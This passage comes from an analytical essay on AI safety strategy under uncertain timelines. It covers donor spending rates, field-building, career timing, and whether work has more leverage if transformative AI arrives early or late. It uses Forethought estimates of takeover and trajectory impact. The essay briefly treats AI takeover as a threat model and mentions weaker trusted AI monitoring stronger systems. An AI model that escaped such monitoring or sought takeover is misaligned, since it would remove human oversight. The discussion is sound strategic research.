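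With η = 1 and money useless after AGI, the lone donor's rule gave a best spending rate of 14.4% a year for a median arrival time of five years and 4.0% for a median of 20. If the true median is 20 years and the donor spends 14.4% a year, the loss is as bad as a 73% cut in every year's spending. If the true median is five years and the donor spends 4.0%, it is as bad as a 43% cut. Spending too fast is worse because the fund is nearly empty for most of the time when it could do good. But the calculation overstates this loss, because a real donor would notice that AGI had not arrived and slow down.

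Changing the probability of short timelines by less than ten percentage points brings little or no gain, as does moving from 40% to 60%. A funder who is already unsure should therefore put little effort into refining the date. People who are highly confident and are acting on it, for example by giving up training to do urgent work, have the most to gain. Cook added that funders in 2022 were spending so slowly that they should have sped up whether timelines were short or long.

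### How the inputs have moved since 2022

Some of Cook and Corlouer's inputs were out of date within weeks. They had estimated that donors linked to effective altruism held $32.3 billion, of which at least $4 billion was for reducing AI risk. More than half of the $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. In their model, halving the starting money lowers the chance of success by 31%, and a poorer funder should spend a smaller share of its money each year.

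Since then the money has increased enormously. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the total at about $400 billion but calls it highly uncertain. If 15% of that went to AI risk, the share that Cook and Corlouer assumed, the fund would be $60 billion, or 15 times their figure. In their model, ten times as much money doubled the chance of success and made the best spending rate much higher. However, much of this wealth has been pledged but not yet given.

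Forecasts of an earlier arrival also favour spending faster. The Metaculus median for AGI was 18 years away in October 2022 and seven years away by February 2026, which moves a funder who relies on it from the middle column of the table to the left column. A funder who still expects AGI around 2050 has 24 years left instead of 28, a much smaller change.

The old estimate of what funders spend is also out of date. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, and Smith writes that it is on track for $2 billion in 2026. Those totals cover all causes, so they do not give a new rate for AI risk. Ransohoff expects the new donors to give away 10% of their assets a year, which Asterisk considers plausible. That would match the best rate for medium difficulty and a median AGI date of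 2050, so donors would gain little by spending faster unless AGI comes earlier.

It is unclear whether the price of influence now favors buying it early. The essay *We need unhobbled donors* argued in May 2026 that a dollar could buy things that year that it could not buy in 2028, partly because the Trump administration was still developing its stance on AI. In Cook and Corlouer's model, an expected rise in price is a reason to buy influence early, but a rise that has already happened makes influence less attractive relative to research.

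### Saving for the last few years before AGI

Cook and Corlouer assumed that money would achieve little during the fire alarm, but MacAskill now thinks almost the opposite about large donors. In Forethought's podcast episode on saving for the intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself, he argues that AGI is not a hard deadline for spending. He says that donors could make 10 to 100 times their money by investing in AI, and that organisations staffed by AI could then grow without a long search for people.

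Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft of MacAskill's argument had a large donor giving away about 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. She thinks the figure should be 30–50%. Spread evenly from August 2026, these figures come to roughly 1.5% and 9–15% of the budget a year.

Her main objection is that other donors own AI shares too. Someone with $1 billion might be able to provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. If AI shares rise tenfold, that donor will have $10 billion, but the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will have become $1 trillion a year, so the donor's portion of the total will fall from half to 1%. She also argues that new organisations need years to find out what works and to earn trust, and that people may have lost control of events by the time AI can run a foundation. She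 was writing for Manifund, which distributes grants and would gain from faster giving, but her point about the donor's shrinking portion holds regardless. Cook also favours giving faster, because he thinks money will most likely be useless after AGI.

The size of the returns is also in dispute. When a reader suggested that funds betting on AI might earn 50–100% a year, Dickens replied that recent success is a poor reason to expect more, because other investors have seen the same results and prices already reflect them. He generally assumes a 5% return after inflation.

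AI shares are also a risky way to save for a late arrival, because their prices depend partly on the hope that AGI is near and would probably fall if it turned out to be decades away. The Next Web points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI now rises and falls with the value of the companies under scrutiny. A long delay could therefore shrink both a donor's savings and everyone else's giving, just when the work needed another 20 years of funding. Cook and Corlouer's model leaves this out, because the fund's growth in it does not depend on when AGI arrives. Donors who want their money to last through a delay should keep much of it in investments that do not depend on AI.

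## Investing in people, research and institutions

Other things besides money can grow during a long wait for transformative AI (TAI). A researcher can train students who later train their own, a movement can recruit people who recruit others, and someone who takes a junior government post in 2027 may run a department by 2045. These investments can grow faster than shares, but each has a limit, and most achieve little if TAI arrives early.

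### When an hour of work does the most good

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on existential risks is worth most. His argument for working later is that the further away a danger is, the less people can tell about what form it will take or how to prevent it. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was larger, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

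Other work is worth more when people do it early. If a movement is training specialists in one risk but needs generalists, it should find out soon, because it wastes more effort each year it continues. Individuals and organisations should also improve themselves early, through a degree, better management or political influence, because they then have longer to use what they gain. Ord included only improvements that last and need little upkeep. Early work can also produce more labour later. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could well yield a hundred hours of other people's work, and that using labour for growth or for setting direction could be ten times as valuable.

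Ord was least sure about serial work, whose steps must be done in order. Builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Deep research may be similar, in which case hiring many researchers in the final year could not make up for a late start. But the business examples he knew suggested a head start of about two years at most, which is little compared with the risk of spending a decade on the wrong problem.

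He concluded that people should put more effort into direction, self-improvement and growth for about a decade, and then turn increasingly to research on specific risks. He allowed for some early research to check that a danger was real, to win academic respect, or to give a young movement something concrete to show supporters.

The point about nearsightedness has held up well. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, did not exist until 2017, so nobody in 2014 could have tested a safety technique on them. The timetable has held up less well. Ord relied on surveys that put roughly human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, but his own median for TAI is now only 12 years away, and his decade of building ended in 2024. By his reasoning, the balance should already have moved towards direct work, although anyone planning for TAI to arrive in 2045 or later still has at least 19 years,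 and a stronger reason to keep building.

### How fields grow, and where they stop

Ord gives two examples of growth from his own career in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. One began when he was a graduate student and planned to donate much of his lifetime income to people in the poorest countries. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can to persuade others to do the same, and after 17 years it had more than 10,000 members. Ord says they have had thousands of times as much impact as he would have had alone. That total includes gifts from members who would have donated anyway, and many people besides the founders contributed to it, but even a small fraction of it would be far more than he could have achieved alone.

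Ord's other example is AI governance, the study of how governments and institutions should manage AI. Ord didn't know what the term meant when he first met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field. Ten years later the field has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice.

Both examples are successes that Ord picked with hindsight. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives a broader figure, putting the effective altruism community's past growth at 10–25% a year. At those rates, a movement would grow 7- to 87-fold over 20 years, whereas money invested at 5% would grow 2.7-fold.

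No movement can grow at such rates indefinitely. Ord expected growth to level off once a movement had recruited the people who were easiest to reach or already inclined to join. This levelling off greatly changes the value of an early recruit. Suppose a field has 1,000 people and grows at 20% a year, compounded continuously, but can never have more than 10,000 members. Its growth slows as it approaches that limit, following an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The table shows how many more people the field will have later if one extra person joins today.

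| Years from now | Extra people, no limit | Extra people, limit of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 55 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 403 | 0.2 |

If the field can only grow to a certain size, an extra recruit makes the most difference after about ten years. By year 30 the field is almost full, and nearly everyone the recruit brought in would have joined by then anyway. Recruiting early is therefore a better investment if TAI arrives in the mid-2030s than if it arrives in the 2050s, unless the field is very far from its maximum size.

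If transformative AI arrives late, raising the limit would do more good. In the same example, raising it by 1% adds nearly 100 people after 30 years. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) makes the related argument that the field may only be able to achieve its goals with a broader base of supporters. Fast growth also has drawbacks, since newcomers can dilute a movement's standards or change its aims.

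A growing field may also have the wrong mix of people. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities. He found that too few people were trying to get policies adopted or to communicate the risks. Ord wanted people to correct this kind of error early, because each new cohort of researchers makes it harder to fix.

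A shortage of experienced staff also limits research. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd said that the AI testing organisation METR had about 30 promising projects but enough people for only one or two a quarter. At that rate, the projects would take roughly four to eight years. More trained researchers would speed this up, but the people best able to train them are often already doing the projects. Training therefore slows research at first and speeds it up later, so it is worthwhile only if transformative AI arrives late enough for research to benefit.

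### Skills and seniority

Todd's advice on careers depends on a person's age and position as well as AI forecasts. He described three scenarios to Qureshi, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), he suggested people ask when their impact will peak instead of when AGI will arrive. A senior official may already be near that peak, while someone who is 25 now will be 44 in 2045, old enough to hold a senior post.

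Some skills will lose their value before then. Todd expects AI to raise the pay and employment of many workers while it can do only part of their job, then lower both once it can do all of it. Bank tellers have already been through this cycle. Cash machines halved the staff each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open, and the total number of tellers rose for 20 years until people started banking on their phones. Todd thinks social skills, complex physical skills and judgement in messy situations will hold their value longer.

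He also says that people can move into AI policy, communications or operations within a few months, even without a background in AI. If so, a young person planning for a late arrival can build general skills elsewhere and specialise when the problems are clearer. Ord likewise recommended general-purpose resources in 2014 because people can redirect them if their first guess about the danger was wrong.

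Seniority is much harder to acquire quickly. In his 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord compared a newly deployed superintelligent AI to a brilliant new graduate. It might be the best candidate for any entry-level job but still be unready to run Apple, because a chief executive needs relationships, trust and knowledge of how the company works. He guessed that AI might take between six months and 20 years to reach senior performance after entering an organisation, depending on the job. Pooling experience across many copies could shorten this. If the longer end of his range is right, experienced people will remain valuable for years after AGI.

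Political influence may take more work to maintain than Ord allowed for in his 2014 analysis, since influence over AI companies fades quickly in Cook and Corlouer's model. An official's rank and reputation probably last longer than a lobbyist's contacts, though losing an election can abruptly end a political career.

### What a project loses if TAI comes first

Ord used to think there was no time to write another book about existential risk. A book needs about five years to have an effect, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher and write it, then wait for publication and at least another year for readers to respond. But Ord puts the chance of TAI within five years at only 1 in 5. If the book would do an amount of good V when it appears in time and none otherwise, its expected value is

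80% × V + 20% × 0 = 0.8V.

So the chance of being too late reduces the project's value by a fifth, and Ord now thinks he gave that danger too much weight. He had similar doubts about starting his earlier book, *The Precipice*. He now counts it among the best things he has done, because so many people working on major risks tell him it inspired them. These people are a favourable sample, since readers who weren't inspired have no reason to tell him.

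The same calculation works for other projects. If TAI has the same chance of arriving each year and its median date is T years away, a project that pays off after n years keeps 2^(−n/T) of its value.

| Years until the project pays off | Median arrival in 5 years | In 20 years | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 93% | 97% |
| 5 | 50% | 84% | 92% |
| 10 | 25% | 71% | 84% |
| 20 | 6% | 50% | 71% |

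A 20-year project must be 16 times as valuable as one that produces results immediately if the median time to transformative AI is five years, but only 1.4 times as valuable if the median is 40 years.

Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for TAI. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value and still be easily the better choice if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. But such projects are rare, and one that is only twice as good as the alternative loses its advantage if its value falls by 50%.

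Work that pays off later should be discounted for the chance that TAI comes first, and also for the probable growth of AI safety. The field has fewer workers now than it probably will later, so direct work is more valuable today. Ord thinks this second discount sometimes matters more than the first. He also warns against choosing a project by how it would feel to fail. An author whose book comes out too late may feel like a fool but still have made the right choice on the evidence available.

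### Students, politicians and China

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that debating when AGI will arrive is less useful than it first appears, partly because people had already shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility. His argument is persuasive for work that pays off within a year or two, but less so for projects that take decades, as the table shows.

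Forethought gives several examples. Outreach to school and university students is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if this happens in 2035 or 2045, because today's students will have barely started work by 2027. A donor who supports a candidate for state office may wait through several elections before the politician reaches a post with real power over AI. Plans to reduce risk with existing techniques, by contrast, are most useful if AI arrives soon.

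Building a community of AI safety researchers in China would also take years, and Chinese attitudes to safety matter more if TAI is late. Forethought considers China and the United States about equally likely to lead if AI research is not automated until 2045, whereas an American company would very likely be first if it happened in 2027. The main risk is political. Ord thinks China may have invaded Taiwan by 2035, and a war could cut the links between researchers that the project depends on. Western groups also make the work harder when they promote AI safety as a way to beat China.

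The date also affects whom governance specialists should try to influence in their own countries. If TAI arrives before about 2030, one of today's frontier companies will probably build it. In that case, it makes sense to improve safety practices inside those companies and to recruit senior researchers who can contribute immediately. If TAI arrives later, there may be more companies to persuade and governments may be running their own projects, so links with national governments become more important. Ord agrees that the longer AI takes, the more likely national or international projects are to displace companies. He adds that mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters, which could make policies feasible that look impossible today. Someone who had spent 15 years becoming an expert adviser would be well placed to use that chance, perhaps better placed than someone who had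 spent those years building relationships with today's executives.

### Outlasting the AI boom

Investments in people and organisations can lose value as well as gain it. Constantin (2015), in *AI timelines and strategies*, observed that AI booms had come roughly 15 years apart and that the field had lost people and institutions between them. She wrote that innovative companies usually stay at their peak for only a decade or so, while leading universities can last for centuries. She reasoned that if strong AI was many decades away, the organisation that would build it probably did not exist yet, and influencing the current leaders would achieve little.

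Events so far partly support her view. OpenAI and Anthropic, both founded after she wrote, are now among the leaders. But so is Google, her example of a company whose dominance was unlikely to last 50 years, and eleven years is too short a time to tell whether she was right.

Constantin recommended focusing on basic research and teaching if transformative AI is decades away. If universities put the theory of AI safety into standard textbooks, computer science students in 2050 will learn about it even if current interest has come to look like a fad. She compared the task to trying to influence 2015 from 1965. A law or company policy from 1965 might have had no lasting effect, whereas an idea that entered the curriculum could reach each new generation of students.

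Her rule is that a research programme taking 10 to 20 years is pointless if strong AI is ten years away, worth starting now if it is about 50 years away, and can wait if it is more than 100 years away. She also thought a slump in AI would help if safety research could continue while progress on capabilities stopped. That requires funding that does not depend on the boom, and salaried posts for researchers whom companies may no longer want to employ. Universities can offer such posts, but they take years to create, so donors would have to start before the slump.

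### Making people more intelligent

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen advocates one of the slowest options, raising human intelligence so that people are better able to handle AI. The preferred method is reprogenetics, biotechnology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. Benson-Tilsen accepts in *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* (2026) that the children would need at least 15 to 20 years to grow up, and that the method is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years.

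The case for funding work to increase human intelligence rests on the chance that AGI takes decades to arrive. Suppose that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, that its arrival means extinction, and that more intelligent people would eventually find a way to prevent this. If they would succeed in 50 years, humanity has a 7.7% chance of surviving until then (0.95⁵⁰). If more funding brings their success forward to year 40, the chance rises to 12.9%, so the funding reduces the risk of extinction by about five percentage points. With a 10% chance of AGI each year, the reduction is about one point.

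These large gains assume that funding can speed up the work by ten years and that greater intelligence is certain to solve the problem. If funding brings success forward by only one year, from year 50 to year 49, the gain at the 5% rate falls to 0.4 points. If there is also only a 10% chance that the plan works, the gain falls to 0.04 points. Funding the work could still be a good use of a small budget, especially since hardly anyone else is working on intelligence amplification. Benson-Tilsen asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person in AI safety or the third person speeding up intelligence amplification.

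Benson-Tilsen suspects that raising the intelligence of adults would also take decades, although it sounds faster. Nobody knows which change to an adult brain would work. Each experiment would last months or years, and researchers would have to learn from one before designing the next. Reprogenetics needs fewer such experiments because the genes and abilities of people already alive provide much of the evidence. Research on raising adult intelligence is a clearer case of serial work than any in Ord's 2014 essay, and it implies a head start of decades instead of a couple of years.

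A treaty that paused AI would make the project more useful. Benson-Tilsen treats a pause as a top priority but asks what people would do with the extra time. If greater human intelligence is the only lasting solution, achieving it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

One commenter on *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen's appeal to effective altruists, expected enhanced children to need 20 to 25 years before they could do research, and thought it more practical to work on AI alignment directly. Another argued that even discussing the idea revives eugenics, drives people away from the movement and damages its reputation in poorer countries. A third warned that the technology's inventors could not control how governments used it, and that societies have often persecuted groups they saw as genetically inferior. Benson-Tilsen replied that the technology should be cheap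 and widely available, that nobody should press parents to use it, and that society has to work out safeguards first. This reply describes a good outcome but doesn't show how to secure it in every country.

Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner, a worry that Benson-Tilsen discusses in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). Beren Millidge, quoted in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, argues that enhanced humans would be harder to align with human values than AI would be. Millidge expects a future with enhanced humans only in the last decades of this century. If that date is right, even most people with long AI timelines should expect TAI to come first.

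### Leaving slow research for AI to finish

Some slow research may be worth starting even if TAI comes early. Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that people could hand unfinished work to AI systems as soon as those systems are able to continue it. The main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an intelligent system should reason and choose. Human researchers might need decades to make it useful. But if they clarify the problems first, they can direct AI towards the most promising ones. Without that groundwork, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

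Commenters disagreed about who would direct the AI. One thought that the leaders of AI companies would decide, so a research programme they did not respect would get no computing power. Another replied that outside researchers could pay for access to the best models, as they do now. Others doubted that this would last, because companies might keep their strongest systems for themselves, and when progress is very fast a lead of 90 days could be enormous. Wiblin's interview with Ajeya Cotra (2026) covers the companies' plan to turn AI labour towards safety at the critical moment, and Wiblin notes that none has committed to a specific share.

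The most serious objection is that long-term research takes time away from more urgent work, such as monitoring existing models or working on policy. One commenter estimated that, for this reason, short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. An unfinished theory could also point AI in the wrong direction. The plan also assumes that people can trust the AI to do the research honestly, which is a large part of what the research is meant to achieve. Nesov's argument shows that an unfinished agenda has some value, but not that it is valuable enough to compete with urgent work.

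Cheap AI labour also gives people a reason to postpone slow work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would compress decades of progress into years or months. If so, AI might develop in a few months in 2040 a theory that people would otherwise finish in 2045, and much of the human effort already spent on it would have been unnecessary.

How much AI can shorten a project depends on how much of the project is unavoidable waiting. If a 20-year project involves 15 years of thinking and five of waiting, AI that does the thinking ten times faster would cut the total to 6.5 years. If it involves five years of thinking and 15 of waiting, it would still take 15.5 years. People should therefore start work that involves long waits early, and can leave more of the thinking for later. One commenter on Nesov's essay gave the example of research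 on ageing, where scientists have to follow the same people for many years. AI could analyse the records quickly, but only if someone had begun collecting them decades before. It also takes time for children to grow up, officials to earn promotion, and researchers in rival countries to learn to trust one another.

Software is at the other extreme. A commenter suggested delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes the engineering cheap, which is sensible if the project is not urgent.

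The reason TAI is late also matters for these investments. If it is late because companies and governments are slow to change, AI systems capable of research may be available throughout the wait, and people can safely leave many intellectual problems to them. If it is late because AI cannot do original research, such systems will not exist until shortly before TAI arrives. If TAI is 20 years away for this second reason, a theory that takes humans 20 years to develop would be worth starting now, because AI could not do the work much sooner.

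People will still need expertise to judge what AI produces. Ord notes that a researcher who gives AI a four-hour task loses what they would have learned by doing it. If most young researchers work this way, the field could publish more while training fewer people who can tell whether the results are right. Anyone funding training for the 2040s should therefore pay for some research that students do themselves, even when AI could do it faster.

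## Whether effort counts for more if AI arrives early or late

A year of work on AI safety may do more or less good if transformative AI (TAI) arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2045. An effort's leverage at a particular time is the good it does if TAI arrives then. Leverage doesn't include the probability that TAI arrives at that time, which planners have to weigh separately.

Many people in AI safety think leverage is highest if TAI arrives soon, because few people are working on the problem and the danger is greatest. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill questioned this in a January 2026 note for Forethought. They concluded that the arrival date that gives the most leverage depends on the aim of the work and on whether someone is contributing time or money.

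### Two ways to improve the future

Taylor and MacAskill call the first kind of benefit takeover impact. It comes from reducing the risk that AI takes over the world, and equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without an AI takeover. The second kind, trajectory impact, comes from making that future better, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. It equals the improvement in that future's value multiplied by the chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

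A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, puts this into a formula. P is the chance of avoiding a takeover. K is the value of the future without one, on a scale from 0 (no better than a future after an AI takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). If an action changes P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁, the gain is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

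The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80% and a future without one is worth 0.27. Raising that chance by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.27, or 0.0027. Raising the value of that future by 0.01 is worth 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, which is about three times as much. It may be harder, though.

Arguments about leverage usually concern only how much risk people can remove. Taylor and MacAskill's main point is that K also varies with the arrival date, so removing the same amount of risk can be worth more for some arrival dates than for others.

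### The 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios

The three scenarios differ in when AI becomes able to do all AI research and development without people. The likely leader also changes, from an American company in 2027 to either the United States or China in 2045. If AI reaches this point by the end of 2027, few governments or industries will have adapted to it, and no binding international agreement will exist. AI will probably improve very quickly, mainly through better software. The AI safety community will be fairly rich but won't have time to spend most of its money well.

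By 2035, governments and businesses will have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better. AI may have improved public debate or filled it with propaganda, and the risk of engineered pandemics may have risen. The United States will probably still lead in AI, but China might lead instead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips.

In the 2045 scenario, AI is already part of most of the economy. Taylor and MacAskill expect AI to take longer to go from automating AI research to far exceeding human abilities (a slower "takeoff"). That might give people time to put large numbers of human-level AI systems to work on the remaining problems.

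All three scenarios concern technical progress, so they don't cover a world in which AI automates its own research in 2028 but slow institutions delay the wider transformation until 2050. For work on takeover risk, that world may be closer to the 2027 scenario, since the dangerous systems would exist early.

### What the future is worth at each date

To estimate K, Taylor and MacAskill assume that almost all the value of the future depends on reaching a "near-best" outcome. They then estimate the chance of avoiding four kinds of failure, each on the assumption that AI has not taken over and the earlier failures have not happened:

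- **Extreme concentration of power:** fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources.
- **Another catastrophe:** a war or pandemic ends humanity or leaves the survivors less able to build a good future.
- **Bad values:** too few of the people with power have values that careful reflection would turn into good ones.
- **Failed reflection or bargaining:** people fix their values too early, adopt corrupting ideas, or fail to make deals with those who want something different.

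They also include the chance of a near-best future if nothing on this list goes wrong, but set it to 1 at every date because they have no strong view on how it varies.

| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding another catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
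| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Successful reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value of the future (product)** | **0.210** | **0.275** | **0.157** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.042** |

Taylor's figure for 2035, for example, is 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.275. That is 31% higher than her figure for 2027, and MacAskill's rises by 56% between the same years. They worked from rounded products, which gave 29% and 54%, and summarised the result as 30–50%.

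The note gives 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 scenario, but her four factors multiply to 0.157. Unless one of the factors is a misprint, she values the 2035 future 75% more highly than the 2045 one, not 93% more. Either way, she ranks 2035 best, followed by 2027 and then 2045. MacAskill ranks them in the same order, but his figures for 2027 and 2045 are almost equal.

Nearly all the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the last two factors. With only the first two, the 2035 future is worth 4% more on Taylor's numbers and 6% more on MacAskill's. Someone whose only goal is to avoid a takeover, a tyranny and a global catastrophe can therefore treat the two dates as about equally valuable, and consider only when their work would remove the most risk.

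Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in their numbers. Taylor calls most of hers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about reflection and bargaining. Before doing the exercise, they thought a late arrival would probably lead to the best future, because an early one seemed so chaotic. Afterwards, they thought a slightly different model, or making the estimates on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. They consider the framework more important than the result.

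### Who has the most leverage at which date

The estimates imply that someone who could reduce the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.6 points there.

Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably pass this test. If AI research is automated by 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, because new researchers need training and new projects need time to grow.

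For funders, they favour dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two but much easier over a decade. A slower takeoff would also give funders longer to hire AI workers.

The threshold is clear, but the note doesn't estimate how much risk anyone can remove at each date. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) offers rival numbers, giving work three times as much leverage if TAI arrives before 2029 as if it arrives in 2029–2036, and a third as much if it arrives after 2036. If these multipliers measure risk reduction alone, work still has about twice as much leverage if TAI arrives early as if it arrives in 2035, after allowing for the more valuable future that would follow the later arrival. But tlevin adapted the multipliers from the median answers to a somewhat different question in an internal 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving, and warns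 that they could be completely wrong.

Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people who want to improve the future focus on scenarios where transformative AI arrives around 2045, because they think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes later. They expect that by then the field will have grown, researchers will know more, and a slower takeoff will make it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones.

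Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70% if transformative AI arrives in 2027 and 90% if it arrives in 2045. The same improvement to the future is worth 29% more in the 2045 case. That advantage disappears if people lose just over a fifth of their ability to make such improvements by then, which could easily happen. AI safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies, so those companies may listen to unusual concerns, such as whether AI systems can have experiences. A government project or a Chinese company would probably be harder to reach.

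On the other hand, by 2045 people may have found much better ways to improve the future. Researchers have studied some of the threats, including AI-assisted coups, in depth for only a few years. Taylor and MacAskill don't know which effect is larger, so their advice to focus on 2045 is weaker than their advice on direct work.

### Why leverage depends on the date

People were listing these reasons well before the Forethought note. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, Daniel Kokotajlo, posting as kokotajlod (2020), asked other forum users to help list them because his own timelines were getting shorter. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives a fuller list for both sides. The table combines the main reasons from these discussions and the note.

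| Reason | Favours | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Few people are working on the problem | Early arrival | A long slump in AI could drive people away again |
| People can predict which companies, methods and leaders will matter | Early | Those leaders may not listen |
| A war or pandemic could happen before TAI | Early | The effect is small if the yearly risk is low |
| A takeover is more likely | Early | Extra effort achieves little if a takeover is nearly certain |
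| Money, skills and movements have time to grow | Late | Work that nobody builds on does not grow |
| Researchers will understand the problem better | Late | Today's research may be about the wrong kind of AI |
| Some work has steps that take years | Late | AI may shorten some of them |
| Current leaders may be hostile to regulation | Late | Their successors may be no better |
| Humanity may have a real chance only if AI is late | Late | This assumes that early arrival is close to hopeless |
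| Society has longer to prepare for a good future | Late | Authoritarian governments may lead by then |

Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on early arrival are slightly stronger and suggests planning around the date by which TAI has a 30% chance of arriving. Ord's forecast gives about a 20% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2038, which puts that date at roughly 2033. Delaney also thinks people should focus on different arrival dates even if they agree on the forecast, with staff at leading AI companies concentrating on very early arrival and school pupils on later dates.

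### Fewer people and a more familiar world

The strongest reason to think effort counts for more if AI arrives early is that so few people are working on the problem. Suppose the total amount of safety research done so far grows by 20% a year. An hour of research today would then be 4.3 times as large a share of the total in 2027 as in 2035, and 27 times as large a share as in 2045. If returns are logarithmic, that hour would do 4.3 times as much good if AI arrived in 2027 rather than 2035, and 27 times as much as if it arrived in 2045. Even 4.3 is well above the threshold of 1.3 to 1.6.

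But this applies only to effort that does not grow. If someone spends the hour recruiting a researcher who recruits others, and their combined work also grows by 20% a year, its share of the total stays the same. The small size of the field is therefore a much stronger reason to focus on early arrival for researchers than for people who train or recruit them.

The field might not keep growing either. One reply to *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* suggested that the problem could be neglected if TAI arrives very early or very late. If people stopped thinking about AI safety after a long slump in AI, someone still working on it in 2045 could have more influence than someone in the crowded field of 2035. This would require interest to collapse, which becomes less likely the longer AI remains useful and widespread.

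Ord's point that people can predict little about distant dangers is a second argument that effort counts for more if AI arrives early. According to tlevin's summary, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks people who expect TAI soon can aim their work more precisely, since they probably know which countries and companies will build it, which techniques they will use and who will be in power.

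Past guesses about the technology suggest that this advantage is real. In the 2020 discussion, one person replied that the AI methods of the time were harder to make safe than the more transparent designs that might replace them, which was a reason to expect better chances if AI arrived late. Taylor and MacAskill suggest almost the opposite, that today's language models may be unusually easy to align because they learn from human writing and so already understand a good deal about human values. A system that had learned from scratch to win strategy games might be much harder to align. Anyone who chose a research programme in 2020 on the assumption that later AI would be more transparent would have chosen badly.

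Knowledge also improves over time, which seems to favour late arrival. But a reply in the 2020 discussion raises a good objection. Today's researchers already know a lot about what TAI will be like if it is near, but they know less if it is far away, and may then need years just to reach the same understanding. According to the reply, the two effects roughly cancel out. That seems too pessimistic about general knowledge, such as how to make treaties work, which people can keep improving whatever kind of AI arrives.

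### When greater danger raises leverage

Two of the arguments in the table both start from the belief that TAI is more dangerous if it arrives early, but they lead to opposite conclusions. The first, which Delaney calls "firefighting", is that if the overall risk of catastrophe is low, most of it probably comes from unusually early arrivals, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on those.

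The second is "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games. A losing player should assume that one of the few cards that could still win the game will come up, because otherwise nothing they do matters. Likewise, someone who thinks humanity will almost certainly fail if TAI comes soon should prepare for a late arrival.

Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve shows why both views can be right. On this curve, a small extra effort raises the chance of success in proportion to Q × (1 − Q), where Q is the chance of success without it, so the effort helps most when Q is 50%.

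| | Takeover risk if TAI is early | Takeover risk if TAI is late | Effect of the same effort, early compared with late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | 5% | 3.4 times as large |
| Pessimist | 98% | 80% | An eighth as large |

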